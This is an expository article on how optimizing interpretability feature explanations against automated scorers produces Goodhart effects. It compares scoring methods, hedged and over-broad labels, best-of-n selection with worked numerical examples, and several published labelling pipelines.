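# Goodhart effects when feature explanations are optimized against automated scorers

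## Feature explanations, their scorers, and Goodhart's law

A feature explanation is a short text that describes what activates one small part of a neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use these texts as labels, such as "legal clauses", so that readers don't have to search through hundreds of raw text samples. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 both to write such labels for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and to grade them. Much of the later work has kept this arrangement.

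The score is a proxy for the explanation's accuracy. Goodhart's law, a warning from economics, gives reasons to expect that when people select, revise or train for a higher score, some of the improvement will not reflect greater accuracy.

### Features, and why machines label them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called an activation vector. A neuron is a single position in this list, and its activation is the number at that position. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so any short label for them is wrong or vague. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) say this happens because models represent each concept with a combination of neurons, which lets them hold more concepts than they have neurons.

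A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list f and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W₁(x − b₀) + b₁)  and  x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here σ is a simple non-linear function, and training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. Training penalizes the squared error between x and x̂. In the standard form it also penalizes the sum of the entries of f, which pushes most of them to zero. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 entries were non-zero at any one token, although some of the SAEs had 131,000 entries per layer. Each entry has a fixed direction in the original model, which is its column of W₂, and a strength that varies with the text. From here on, "feature" means either a neuron or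 a direction that a network such as an SAE has learned.

Machines do the labelling because there are too many neurons and features for people to label by hand. GPT-2 XL, small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons of the kind in question, and OpenAI said it automated the work because manual inspection does not scale to models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. SAEs add millions more features. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, put the cost of labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about 1,300 dollars with an open model, compared with about 200,000 dollars for earlier methods. People who lack the time to write a million labels also lack the time to check them, so the grading was automated too.

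### One scoring run, step by step

The procedure of Bills and colleagues at OpenAI remains the reference point. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any one token. The explainer, GPT-4, received these excerpts with the activations written beside the tokens and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

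The grading uses excerpts the explainer has not seen. A simulator, again GPT-4, receives the explanation and the new text but no activations. For each token, it assigns probabilities to the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the scoring code takes the expected value as the predicted activation. If the simulator gives 10% to an activation of 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the prediction for that token is 1.1.

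The last step compares prediction with truth. Let aᵢ be the feature's real activation on token i, sᵢ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ their means over all tokens of all the scored excerpts. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation:

ρ = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

The correlation is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and near 0 when the two are unrelated. It does not depend on units, so the simulator can use a scale of 0 to 10 even though the neuron does not.

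The choice of scoring excerpts matters because most features are inactive on most text, so a small random sample may contain no activations. The usual remedy is "top-and-random" sampling, which mixes excerpts where the feature activates most strongly with excerpts drawn at random. Paulo and colleagues say this reduces variance with little computation but introduces a bias.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, as the method's gold standard. It replaces the neuron's activations in the running model with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes, relative to the change when the neuron is fixed at its average. Because this takes a lot of compute, the team mostly used the correlation score, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute. The score they usually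 used was therefore already a proxy for another score. A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations with a correlation score of 0.8 or above.

Three other types of score recur in the literature. One is the detection score, which measures how well a model can use the explanation to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

For a generation score, a model writes new texts to fit the explanation, and researchers run them through the model under study. The score is how strongly the feature activates on these texts or, in some versions, how many of them activate it at all.

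A reconstruction score applies to explanations of a whole activation vector rather than a single feature. One model describes the vector in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild it from those words alone. The score is usually the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than guessing the mean activation.

### Goodhart's law

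The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Rare but very large errors favour the strong form.

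The goal here is an accurate explanation, one that lets a reader tell which contexts activate the feature and which do not, and the score is the measure. The two are loosely related. Across 81 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Their pipeline did not select explanations by score, however, and Goodhart's law suggests that these correlations may not hold for explanations that were chosen for their high scores or written by a model trained to score well.

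Researchers intended the score to be a target from the start. In its announcement, OpenAI invited others to develop techniques for "higher-scoring explanations". EleutherAI planned to show the explainer its earlier attempts and their scores so that it could improve on them, and Paulo and colleagues proposed using scores as a training signal for explainers.

### Three sources of a false gain

It helps to write the score of an explanation e as a sum:

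score(e) = accuracy(e) + mismatch(e) + quirk(e) + chance(e)

An optimizer raises the left side regardless of which term on the right changes, and any rise that comes from the last three terms is a false gain.

*Chance* is the part of the score that depends on which contexts happened to be sampled. It is large when there are few contexts, and cost keeps the number low. With 100 contexts per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs $3,600 for simulation with an open model and $588 for detection. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ask that the data used for scoring not overlap with the data used for explaining. The procedure of Bills and colleagues meets this requirement as long as each feature gets one explanation. If someone scores ten explanations on the same excerpts and keeps the best, this separation is no longer enough,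 because those excerpts influenced the choice. Strictly, held-out contexts are those that played no part in writing, choosing or revising the explanation.

Lee and colleagues saw a related effect when they compared prompts for the explainer. On neurons with a published score above 0.35, the original OpenAI prompt scored 0.228 and its best rival 0.225. On randomly chosen neurons, the original prompt scored 0.121 and the same rival 0.124. The published scores came from the original prompt, so selecting neurons by those scores favoured it. Both gaps are smaller than the standard errors, so the comparison illustrates the bias but does not measure its size.

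*Quirks* are stable errors of a particular scorer that make some wordings score higher than they deserve. Scoring on more contexts does not help against them. Feldhus and Kopf note that it is hard to tell whether a high simulation score reflects a good description or the simulator's skill at guessing patterns. Some anecdotal evidence comes from Neuronpedia, a website that began as a game in which players wrote explanations and OpenAI's method scored them. One player reported that GPT's explanation had missed an important aspect and still ranked first, so they tried different phrasings to see which would score better. Another complained that the correct answer had received a very low ranking. The players may have been wrong about the neurons. In the extreme case, an explanation might help the simulator through wording that means nothing to a human reader. Atkinson and Feucht call this worry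 "steganography" and note that Bills and colleagues checked for it by confirming that people also prefer the explanations with higher scores.

*Mismatch* remains even if the scorer makes no errors and has unlimited text, because the score measures something other than accuracy. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". If half of all occurrences of "stop" in ordinary text activate the feature, and activation is treated as on or off, a flawless simulator given the label "the word stop" gets a correlation of about √0.5, or 0.71, on ordinary text, since it marks twice as many tokens as it should. Under top-and-random sampling, the same label can score close to 1, because the top excerpts contain the activating cases and the random ones contain hardly any "stop", so the mistakes don't show up. Other scores err in other directions,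 and some reward hedged labels, which list many possibilities so that one will fit.

The distinction is useful because each term needs a different check. Testing an explanation on fresh contexts detects the effect of chance. Testing it with a scorer that wasn't used in the optimization detects the effect of the original scorer's quirks, provided the new scorer doesn't share them. Neither check detects mismatch if the new scorer computes the same kind of score on the same kind of sample. Detecting mismatch takes a different measure or a human judge.

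Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures by mechanism. The *regressional* variant, which best describes failures due to chance, requires only that the measure equal the goal plus noise. If accuracy and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of a candidate's lead over the mean score is, on average, noise. They consider this effect unavoidable. The *extremal* variant arises when optimization moves into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. A quirk or mismatch that is negligible among ordinary labels may dominate among the unusual ones that an optimizer finds. In the *causal* variant, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a rewording raises the simulator-based score but tells a reader nothing new. The *adversarial* variant involves a second agent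 with its own goals. An explainer in training comes closest to this, even without ill will, because its reward replaces the researcher's goal.

### How hard the optimization pushes

The mildest form of optimization is selection, in which the explainer writes several candidate explanations and the researcher keeps the one with the highest score. Selection can only find explanations the explainer would have written anyway. Its typical risk is that when many candidates are about equally good, the winner is often the one that happened to suit the sample.

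Revision goes further because the wording itself can adapt to particular test contexts. The explainer receives its scores, or the contexts where its label failed, and writes a new version. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 propose counterexamples and revise its explanations based on the activations.

Training the explainer is the strongest form of optimization against a scorer. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a generation score to sort candidate explanations into better and worse ones, trains the explainer to prefer the better ones, and repeats the process with the improved explainer. This changes how the explainer describes all features at once. Chance should therefore matter less, since lucky draws on thousands of features mostly cancel out. Quirks and mismatch bias scores in the same direction on every feature, so their effects can build up over training.

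### Why false gains matter

A wrong label does more damage when it scores well. Paulo and colleagues note that cheap scoring makes bad explanations easy to filter out, but a wrong label with a high score passes the filter, and the score gives readers a reason to believe it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited OpenAI's explanations for the 0.6% of neurons with the best scores. Even these labels had a precision of only 0.64 as predictions of when the neuron activates, meaning that more than a third of the predicted activations did not occur.

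Scores also influence later research. Lee and colleagues treated descriptions with high simulation scores as highly accurate, and ranked new prompts partly by how closely their output resembled those descriptions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares methods for training SAEs by their mean interpretability score over 100 features per method. GPT-4o writes each description and scores it in the same response, although the study validates GPT-4o's annotations against human annotators. If a method or prompt ranks highest because of a quirk of the scorer, other researchers will adopt it for the wrong reason.

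OpenAI says its long-term aim for this work is to detect safety problems, such as dishonesty, in its largest models. An auditor looking for dishonesty would search the labels for anything that resembles deception, and would pass over a relevant feature if its label described something harmless and had a score of 0.9.

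## Choosing the score: which labels each one favours

For the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers "the bus stop", and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't stop". EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier that sorts contexts into activating and non-activating ones. The broad label has high recall, meaning that it covers most of the activating contexts, but low precision, because many of the contexts it covers don't activate the feature. The narrow label has high precision and low recall.

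Every automatic score weights these two errors, and that weighting determines which labels optimization selects. Simulation scoring gives more weight to recall, because the top-activating and random excerpts it uses rarely contain a "stop" that doesn't activate the feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) traces the example to Bills and colleagues and warns that such failures become more severe as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific.

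### Why random text favours broad labels

Detection scoring has the same weakness when its negatives, the contexts that don't activate the feature, come from random text. Suppose a narrow label competes with a hedged label that lists many possibilities for the same feature. A label "accepts" a context if someone following the label would predict activation there. The acceptance rates in this table are invented, and the scores are calculated from them.

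| | Narrow label | Hedged label |
|---|---|---|
| Activating contexts accepted | 60% | 100% |
| Random negatives accepted | 2% | 10% |
| Close negatives accepted | 10% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy with random negatives | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy with close negatives | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Precision on ordinary text | 3% | 1% |

Balanced accuracy, a common detection score, averages the share of activating contexts that the label matches and the share of negatives that it doesn't match. With random negatives, the narrow label scores (0.60 + 0.98)/2 = 0.79 and the hedged label scores (1.00 + 0.90)/2 = 0.95. With close negatives, which resemble the activating contexts but don't activate the feature, the narrow label scores higher.

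The last row assumes that the feature activates in one context in 1,000, or 1,000 contexts in a million. The narrow label matches 600 of these and about 20,000 others, so its precision is about 3%. The hedged label matches all 1,000 and about 100,000 others, so its precision is about 1%. Although the hedged label has a detection score of 0.95, about 99 of every 100 contexts it matches in ordinary text would not activate the feature.

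Adding an item to a label raises balanced accuracy whenever the item newly covers a larger share of the activating contexts than of the negatives. With random negatives this condition is easy to meet, because any specific item, say "references to vampires", hardly ever occurs in random text. The explainer can therefore add guesses with almost no loss in score, and one lucky guess makes up for many bad ones.

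Changing the formula does not solve the problem if the sample stays the same. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a standard measure for rare events. When half the sampled contexts are activating, the hedged label still scores higher (0.95 against 0.74). At the true frequency of one in 1,000, the narrow label scores higher (0.056 against 0.020). For these two labels, the order reverses once the feature activates in fewer than one context in eleven.

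Real samples are small, and the share of activating examples in them is far from the feature's true frequency. EleutherAI's first pipeline drew 50 activating examples and 20 random negatives for each feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses ten random negative sentences per feature, and a label that accepts 10% of random text has a 35% chance of passing all ten without an error. Even a much larger sample can miss a label that is too broad. A label that accepts only 0.5% of random text has a 61% chance of making no mistakes on 100 random negatives, but if the feature fires on one in 1,000 examples, the label's precision is at most 17%. Most of the features that Paulo and colleagues studied are rarer than that. They conclude that random negatives cannot show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in a particular context.

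Testing on close negatives reveals such errors with far fewer texts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports two detection scores per group of features, one with up to 50 random inactive examples and one with up to 50 inactive examples on which a similar feature fires. Keeping the scores separate makes sense because the difficulty of close negatives depends on how they are chosen, so a score based on them doesn't measure precision on ordinary text either.

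A program can measure precision directly for some features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls precision extremely expensive to evaluate with a GPT-4 simulator, and instead uses short token patterns with wildcards as explanations. These take little compute to run over a lot of text, but they can express only simple rules. One such explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56.

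### What the scores reward in practice

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for which a list-like label scored higher on detection than a narrow one (0.93 versus 0.74). When the explainer saw only the strongest activations, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it wrote a list that included buffers, zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy.

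The list's higher score is at least partly justified. The activating texts also include "buffet", "rebuffs" and the goalkeeper Buffon, so the feature seems to respond mostly to the letters "buff", and the list comes closer to that than the narrow label does. But neither label states this simple rule, and a detection score of 0.93 gives nobody a reason to look for it. The explainer's prompt also included an instruction not to list possible interpretations, which suggests that an instruction alone won't prevent such lists.

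Vagueness alone does not raise a label's score. For another feature, the explainer was given examples from the whole range of activations and wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description fits most English text, including the negatives, so its detection score was 0.54, close to guessing. A label about food and leftovers, written from the strongest activations, scored 0.89. The riskier labels are lists of items that are each rare in the negatives.

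The other scores reward different properties. In fuzzing, a variant of detection, the scorer receives texts with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marks are correct. This favours labels that name the right kind of token but neglect its context. Paulo and colleagues found that a label about verbs linking a subject to additional information scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. To score well on simulation, a label must indicate more exactly where the feature is active. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to guess which parts of the address were active.

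An embedding score uses a small model to measure how similar in meaning the label and the text are, so it favours labels that name a topic. For a feature that responds to the word "plus", a label about conjunctions and additional information scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding. Apart from the word itself, the sentences containing "plus" had little in common with a description of grammar. Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores, 0.44 with detection scores and 0.28 with embedding scores. Optimizing labels for one of these scores may therefore do little to improve another.

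### Scores based on generated texts

Generation scores expose many over-broad labels, because texts written from such labels often fail to activate the feature. For example, He and colleagues describe a feature that did not activate on texts written from a label about web development, but did on texts from a narrower label about the programming language Dart.

The generated texts all fit the label, so they can't show which activating contexts the label leaves out. An incomplete label such as "stop after don't" can therefore get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues explain why this is hard to fix within the method. Researchers usually count the generated texts as examples of the concept and texts from an existing dataset as non-examples, even though some of the dataset texts also contain the concept. They therefore choose measures that change little when some examples are wrongly counted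 as non-examples, but these measures also change little when a label is incomplete.

A narrow label can score higher than the correct one. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" with strength 10 after "don't" and 6 after "won't". Texts written from the label "stop after don't" average 10. Texts written from the complete label, "stop after don't or won't", average 8 if half use each word. An optimizer that maximizes average activation would therefore drop "won't" from the label.

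Broad labels can also slip through if the generator happens to write the right kind of text. EleutherAI points out that a model given the label "stop" might write only sentences with "don't", so that the label passes and the role of "won't" remains hidden. The chance of such luck grows if the score is the best result among several texts. Suppose that a text written from a list-like label hits the trigger with a chance of 0.2, and that the texts are independent. The average over five texts is then 0.2, but the chance that at least one of them hits is

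1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

A precise label whose texts each have a 0.6 chance of a hit reaches 0.99 under the same rule. Its lead over the list shrinks from 3:1 to about 3:2, so the rule penalizes the list only slightly for its wrong items. With ten texts, the list reaches 0.89. If the generator writes one text for each of five items, a list with one correct item is certain to score a hit.

Whether the score uses the average or the best result determines which error the optimizer learns to make. In the example with strengths 10 and 6, taking the best of five texts removes nearly all of the narrow label's advantage, because the complete label will almost always produce at least one "don't". But taking the best result also lets lists full of wrong guesses score well. It is better to measure precision on generated texts and recall on real ones, then combine the two in an F1 score. *Rigorously Assessing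 Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did this, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend it.

### Two tests for the score itself

Oikarinen and colleagues also devised two tests that a researcher can run on a measure before anyone optimizes it. They start with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets. The labels "animal" and "pet" both have a recall of 1, and "dog" and "pet" both have a precision of 1, so neither measure alone identifies "pet" as the correct label. Intersection over union is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do either. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

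The tests apply this idea to any measure. Each starts with a list that correctly marks whether the concept is present in each input. The missing-labels test removes half of the positive entries at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many false positives as there are true ones to imitate a label that is too broad. To pass, a measure's score must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the neurons in each test.

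Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on neurons in vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept exactly. The table gives their results for a simulated neuron that is active on one input in 1,000.

| Measure | Loss when half the right labels are missing | Loss when as many wrong labels are added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
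| AUC | 0.25 | 0.0008 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.39 | 0.0002 |
| Precision | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.0003 | 0.33 |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

AUC is the chance that the scorer ranks a random activating context above a random negative, and AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Some generation scores use the mean activation difference, which is the average activation on texts that fit the label minus the average on other texts.

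Of the 18 measures in the study, five passed: correlation on a uniform sample, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and intersection over union. The others fail mostly because they handle rare concepts badly. For example, if a correct label is broadened to cover twice as many inputs, and all the added inputs are false positives, balanced accuracy falls by only γ/(2(1 − γ)), where γ is the share of inputs on which the neuron is active. The loss is 0.056 for a neuron that is active on a tenth of inputs, and 0.0005 for one that is active on one in 1,000. A loss of 0.0005 is too small to detect in a score computed from 100 contexts, and any real gain in recall from the added inputs would raise the score by far more.

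Simulation scoring fails the extra-labels test solely because of how it samples. Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample but fails this one on a top-and-random sample. In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function they knew to check whether each measure scored correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, while F1 reached 0.81 and balanced accuracy 0.80. Most of these neurons came from the final layers of classifiers, so the ranking may differ for features deep inside a language model.

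Random false positives only crudely imitate a real over-broad label. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced them with true superclasses from a dictionary of concepts, balanced accuracy fell noticeably for 65% of the neurons instead of none. Balanced accuracy still failed the test, but the result suggests that a broad label written by a model may lower the score somewhat more than the table implies. The researchers also stress that passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but its ability to pick out correct labels collapses when a constant is added to the neuron's activations.

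### Features with several meanings

A list is sometimes the correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues model a neuron with several meanings as an "or" of concepts, so any single concept is too narrow a label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes one GPT-2 XL feature with three labels: quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. A rule against long labels would force the explainer to omit most of these or replace them with a vague phrase.

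An honest list differs from a hedge in that every item accounts for some activating contexts of its own. A single score for the whole label cannot show whether every item does this, so PRISM scores each description separately against the feature's activations.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and breaks existing explanations apart. A language model first writes long raw explanations that keep every plausible cue. A second step splits them into single conditions, each a complete sentence of the form "This neuron activates when ...". A clustering program then groups sentences with similar meanings and keeps the most central sentence of each group. The last step revises each of these labels separately, using a simulation score as feedback. This method produced an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two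 smaller models.

These counts depend on the explainer's phrasing, because the program clusters sentences rather than the activating texts. In one worked example, three raw explanations of a neuron in layer 5 of Llama become six labels. Three of the six concern the "#" sign or the start of comments in code, and could well be one meaning. The first raw explanation, that the neuron responds to words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", is missing from the labels.

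Splitting can also turn one hedged label into several. For another neuron, the three final labels are the name "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and any town in the world. Each label covers the one before it, so one of the three will fit whichever place names trigger the neuron. This hedging would work very well if the neuron's score were its best label's score.

Scores for single meanings are also hard to compare. Suppose that a neuron is either on or off and has K meanings, all rare, equally common and never present together. A perfect label for one meaning then correlates with the whole neuron at only about 1/√K, which is 0.45 for five meanings. Liu and colleagues define the target as the score on the texts that belong to a given meaning, which would avoid this ceiling. But they don't explain how they assign texts to meanings, and in their appendix they compute the correlation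 over a general validation set. Their final scores are lower for Llama (0.39 to 0.52) than for Gemma 2 2B (0.55 to 0.66), whose neurons have about half as many meanings. The ceiling could explain part of that difference.

The scores also don't measure how much splitting the explanations helps, because the full method is compared with a version that lacks the revision step, and both versions split the explanations in the same way.

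### Length limits, prices and separate scores

A fixed length limit is the simplest remedy for hedging. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, ask for labels of at most 20 words. This limit prevents long lists but doesn't make labels more precise. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the labels into search patterns. About half of those labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

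Very short labels are often the broadest, so they can fail to distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalyses 722 features that human experts had labelled, using three words per label on average. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 of them, and 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other. McCann argues from Goodhart's law that an explainer optimized for detection scores will tend toward such generic labels. The data cannot confirm this, because nobody had optimized these labels against a scorer.

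One of McCann's proposals is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that carry the same label. An optimizer could easily evade this penalty, since "plural nouns" and "mostly plural nouns" count as different labels. The method would also penalize two features in different layers that really do respond to the same thing. His other proposal, a discrimination score, is more robust. It tests whether the scorer can use the label to tell texts that activate only the labelled feature from texts that activate only a similar one. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, however it is worded. According to McCann, this score costs roughly 32 times as much as a detection score.

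A penalty per clause is more flexible than a limit, because it allows a long label if each extra clause raises the score by more than the penalty. The penalty is a fixed amount subtracted from the original score for each clause after the first. Suppose that the hedged label from the first table has five clauses and the narrow label has one. With random negatives, the hedged label leads by 0.16, so the penalty must exceed 0.04 per extra clause for the narrow label to win. But that penalty would also remove a clause describing a real second meaning if that meaning accounts for less than 8% of the activating contexts, because the clause would add less than 0.04 to balanced accuracy. With close negatives, the hedged label loses even without a penalty, so a small one is enough to discourage padding.

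The explainer can also avoid a length penalty by merging several clauses into one vague phrase, and only precise measurement of false positives can prevent that. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current scores do not account for length. They consider shorter explanations generally more useful and plan to include length in later scores, but they have not tested a penalty.

Scoring each clause separately is the most direct way to deal with a hedged label. For example, the label "stop after don't, after won't, in road signs, or at the end of a telegram" as a whole matches every activating context and almost no random text, so its detection score is close to 1. Scoring the clauses separately shows that the last two match no activating contexts, so the researcher can delete them.

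A cut-off on each clause's overall score would be a mistake, however, because a correct clause for a rare meaning naturally has low recall. It is better to measure how many of the contexts each clause accepts are activating, and how many activating contexts the label would lose without that clause. The second measure also exposes nested labels such as "Rolla" and "any town", since removing "Rolla" loses no activating contexts. For generation scores, the equivalent is to write the same number of texts for each clause and average over all of them, so that one correct clause can no longer make up for four wrong ones.

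The program must split a label at each "or" but not at an "and". "Stop" and "after don't" are two parts of one condition, and each would look far too broad if scored separately. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for an open model, detection scoring of five clauses per feature would cost about $2,900 for 100,000 features, which is less than a single round of simulation.

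## Picking the best of many candidates: how much of the gain is real

Best-of-n sampling, also called best-of-k, means keeping the highest-scoring of several candidate labels. It usually finds a better label, but its score overstates the improvement.

The highest score among many candidates tends to overstate that candidate's quality, even when the scorer is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over all candidates. Suppose an explainer writes 20 equally good labels, each with a true quality of 0.40, and random variation in the contexts used for scoring shifts each score with a standard deviation of 0.06. The top-scoring label will then score about 0.51, although it is no better than the other 19. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has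 typically overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

If the candidates differ in quality, the winner tends to be both better and luckier than the average candidate. How much of its lead is real depends on how much of the spread in scores comes from differences in quality.

### A worked example

Suppose the candidate explanations for a feature score 0.40 on average, and their scores differ because of three independent, normally distributed components with invented standard deviations.

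| Component | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 20% |
| Chance in the contexts | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 29% |
| Scorer quirks | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 51% |
| Total | 0.112 | 0.0125 | 100% |

The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 20 candidates therefore scores about

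0.40 + 1.87 × 0.112 = 0.61.

The winner leads the average candidate by 0.21. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the real part of such a lead. If quality and error are independent and normal, and the error averages zero, then

expected quality = mean + (score − mean) × Var(quality) / Var(score).

The same reasoning applies to the other two components, so each contributes to the lead in proportion to its variance. About 0.04 of the lead comes from quality, 0.06 from chance and 0.11 from quirks.

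If the same scorer regrades the winner on fresh contexts, only the chance component disappears, and the score falls to 0.40 + 0.71 × 0.21 = 0.55. If an independent scorer grades it on fresh contexts, the first scorer's quirks disappear too, and the score falls to 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.21 = 0.44. A researcher who stops after the first retest would report a gain of 0.15, when the real gain is 0.04. Even 0.44 may be too high, because the example leaves out mismatch, which a second scorer of the same type would share.

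Selection was still worthwhile. A perfect scorer would have picked a label with a quality of 0.49, so the imperfect scorer achieved nearly half of the possible improvement.

### How many candidates are worth their cost

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Winning score | Same scorer, fresh contexts | Independent scorer, fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
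| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.463 | 0.445 | 0.413 |
| 5 | 0.530 | 0.493 | 0.426 |
| 10 | 0.572 | 0.522 | 0.434 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.549 | 0.442 |
| 50 | 0.651 | 0.579 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.456 |

Picking the best of five candidates gives about 60% of the real gain from picking the best of 20. Going from 20 to 100 raises the winning score by 0.071 but quality by only 0.014. At the price Paulo and colleagues give for simulation with an open model, scoring those 80 extra candidates for each of 100,000 features would cost $288,000, plus the cost of generating them.

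With these figures, averaging the scores of two independent scorers improves the choice among 20 candidates as much as doubling the number of candidates does. Above 20, money is better spent on the second scorer than on more candidates. Doubling the number of contexts helps less than adding a scorer, and overtakes doubling the candidates only at about 200 candidates. It is therefore sensible to stop at 10 to 20 candidates in this example.

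How much of the gain is real depends on the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, which can't be inferred from the winning score. If the total spread stays at 0.112, the best of 20 candidates scores 0.61 whatever that share is. Its true quality is 0.41 if quality makes up 5% of the variance, 0.50 if it makes up half, and 0.57 if it makes up 80%.

A researcher can estimate the shares by having two scorers grade the same candidates on two separate sets of contexts. In the example, one scorer's grades on the two sets would correlate at 0.71, while grades from different scorers on different sets would correlate at 0.20. This second correlation equals the share of true quality if the scorers are equally noisy and have unrelated quirks. Twenty candidates for one feature are too few for a reliable estimate, so the calculation should pool many features after subtracting each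 feature's mean score.

There seems to be no published estimate of these shares for competing labels of one feature. The nearest evidence comes from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which measured how scores vary when one part of the procedure changes. On the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of activating examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores. That figure isn't a direct estimate of the chance component, because the explainer also wrote a new label for each draw and because the variance includes differences between features.

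The same study had a model paraphrase each label three times and scored all versions on the same texts. Stable differences between features accounted for 86% of the variance in simulation scores on one model and 93% on the other, so wording mattered little. For fuzzing scores, they accounted for only 24% and 27%. Since the paraphrases should mean the same thing, most of the variation in fuzzing scores came from the wording or from inconsistent grading. The highest-scoring of many candidates would therefore often have won by chance rather than because it described the feature better.

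### Transluce's neuron descriptions

The best-documented use of this method on feature explanations appears in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (October 2024), by Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. They labelled 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta.

They divided a large collection of chats and web pages into three equal parts. The explainer received 10 to 20 of the excerpts from the first part on which the neuron was most active. They chose among the candidate explanations using the 20 most active excerpts and 5 random ones from the second part, and drew a test set of the same kind from the third.

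Simulation with a large prompted model was too slow for so many candidates, so the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations from a label. They trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidate labels, then a second on the labels that the first had ranked highest. This brought the training data closer to accurate labels, but it may also have passed on the first simulator's biases.

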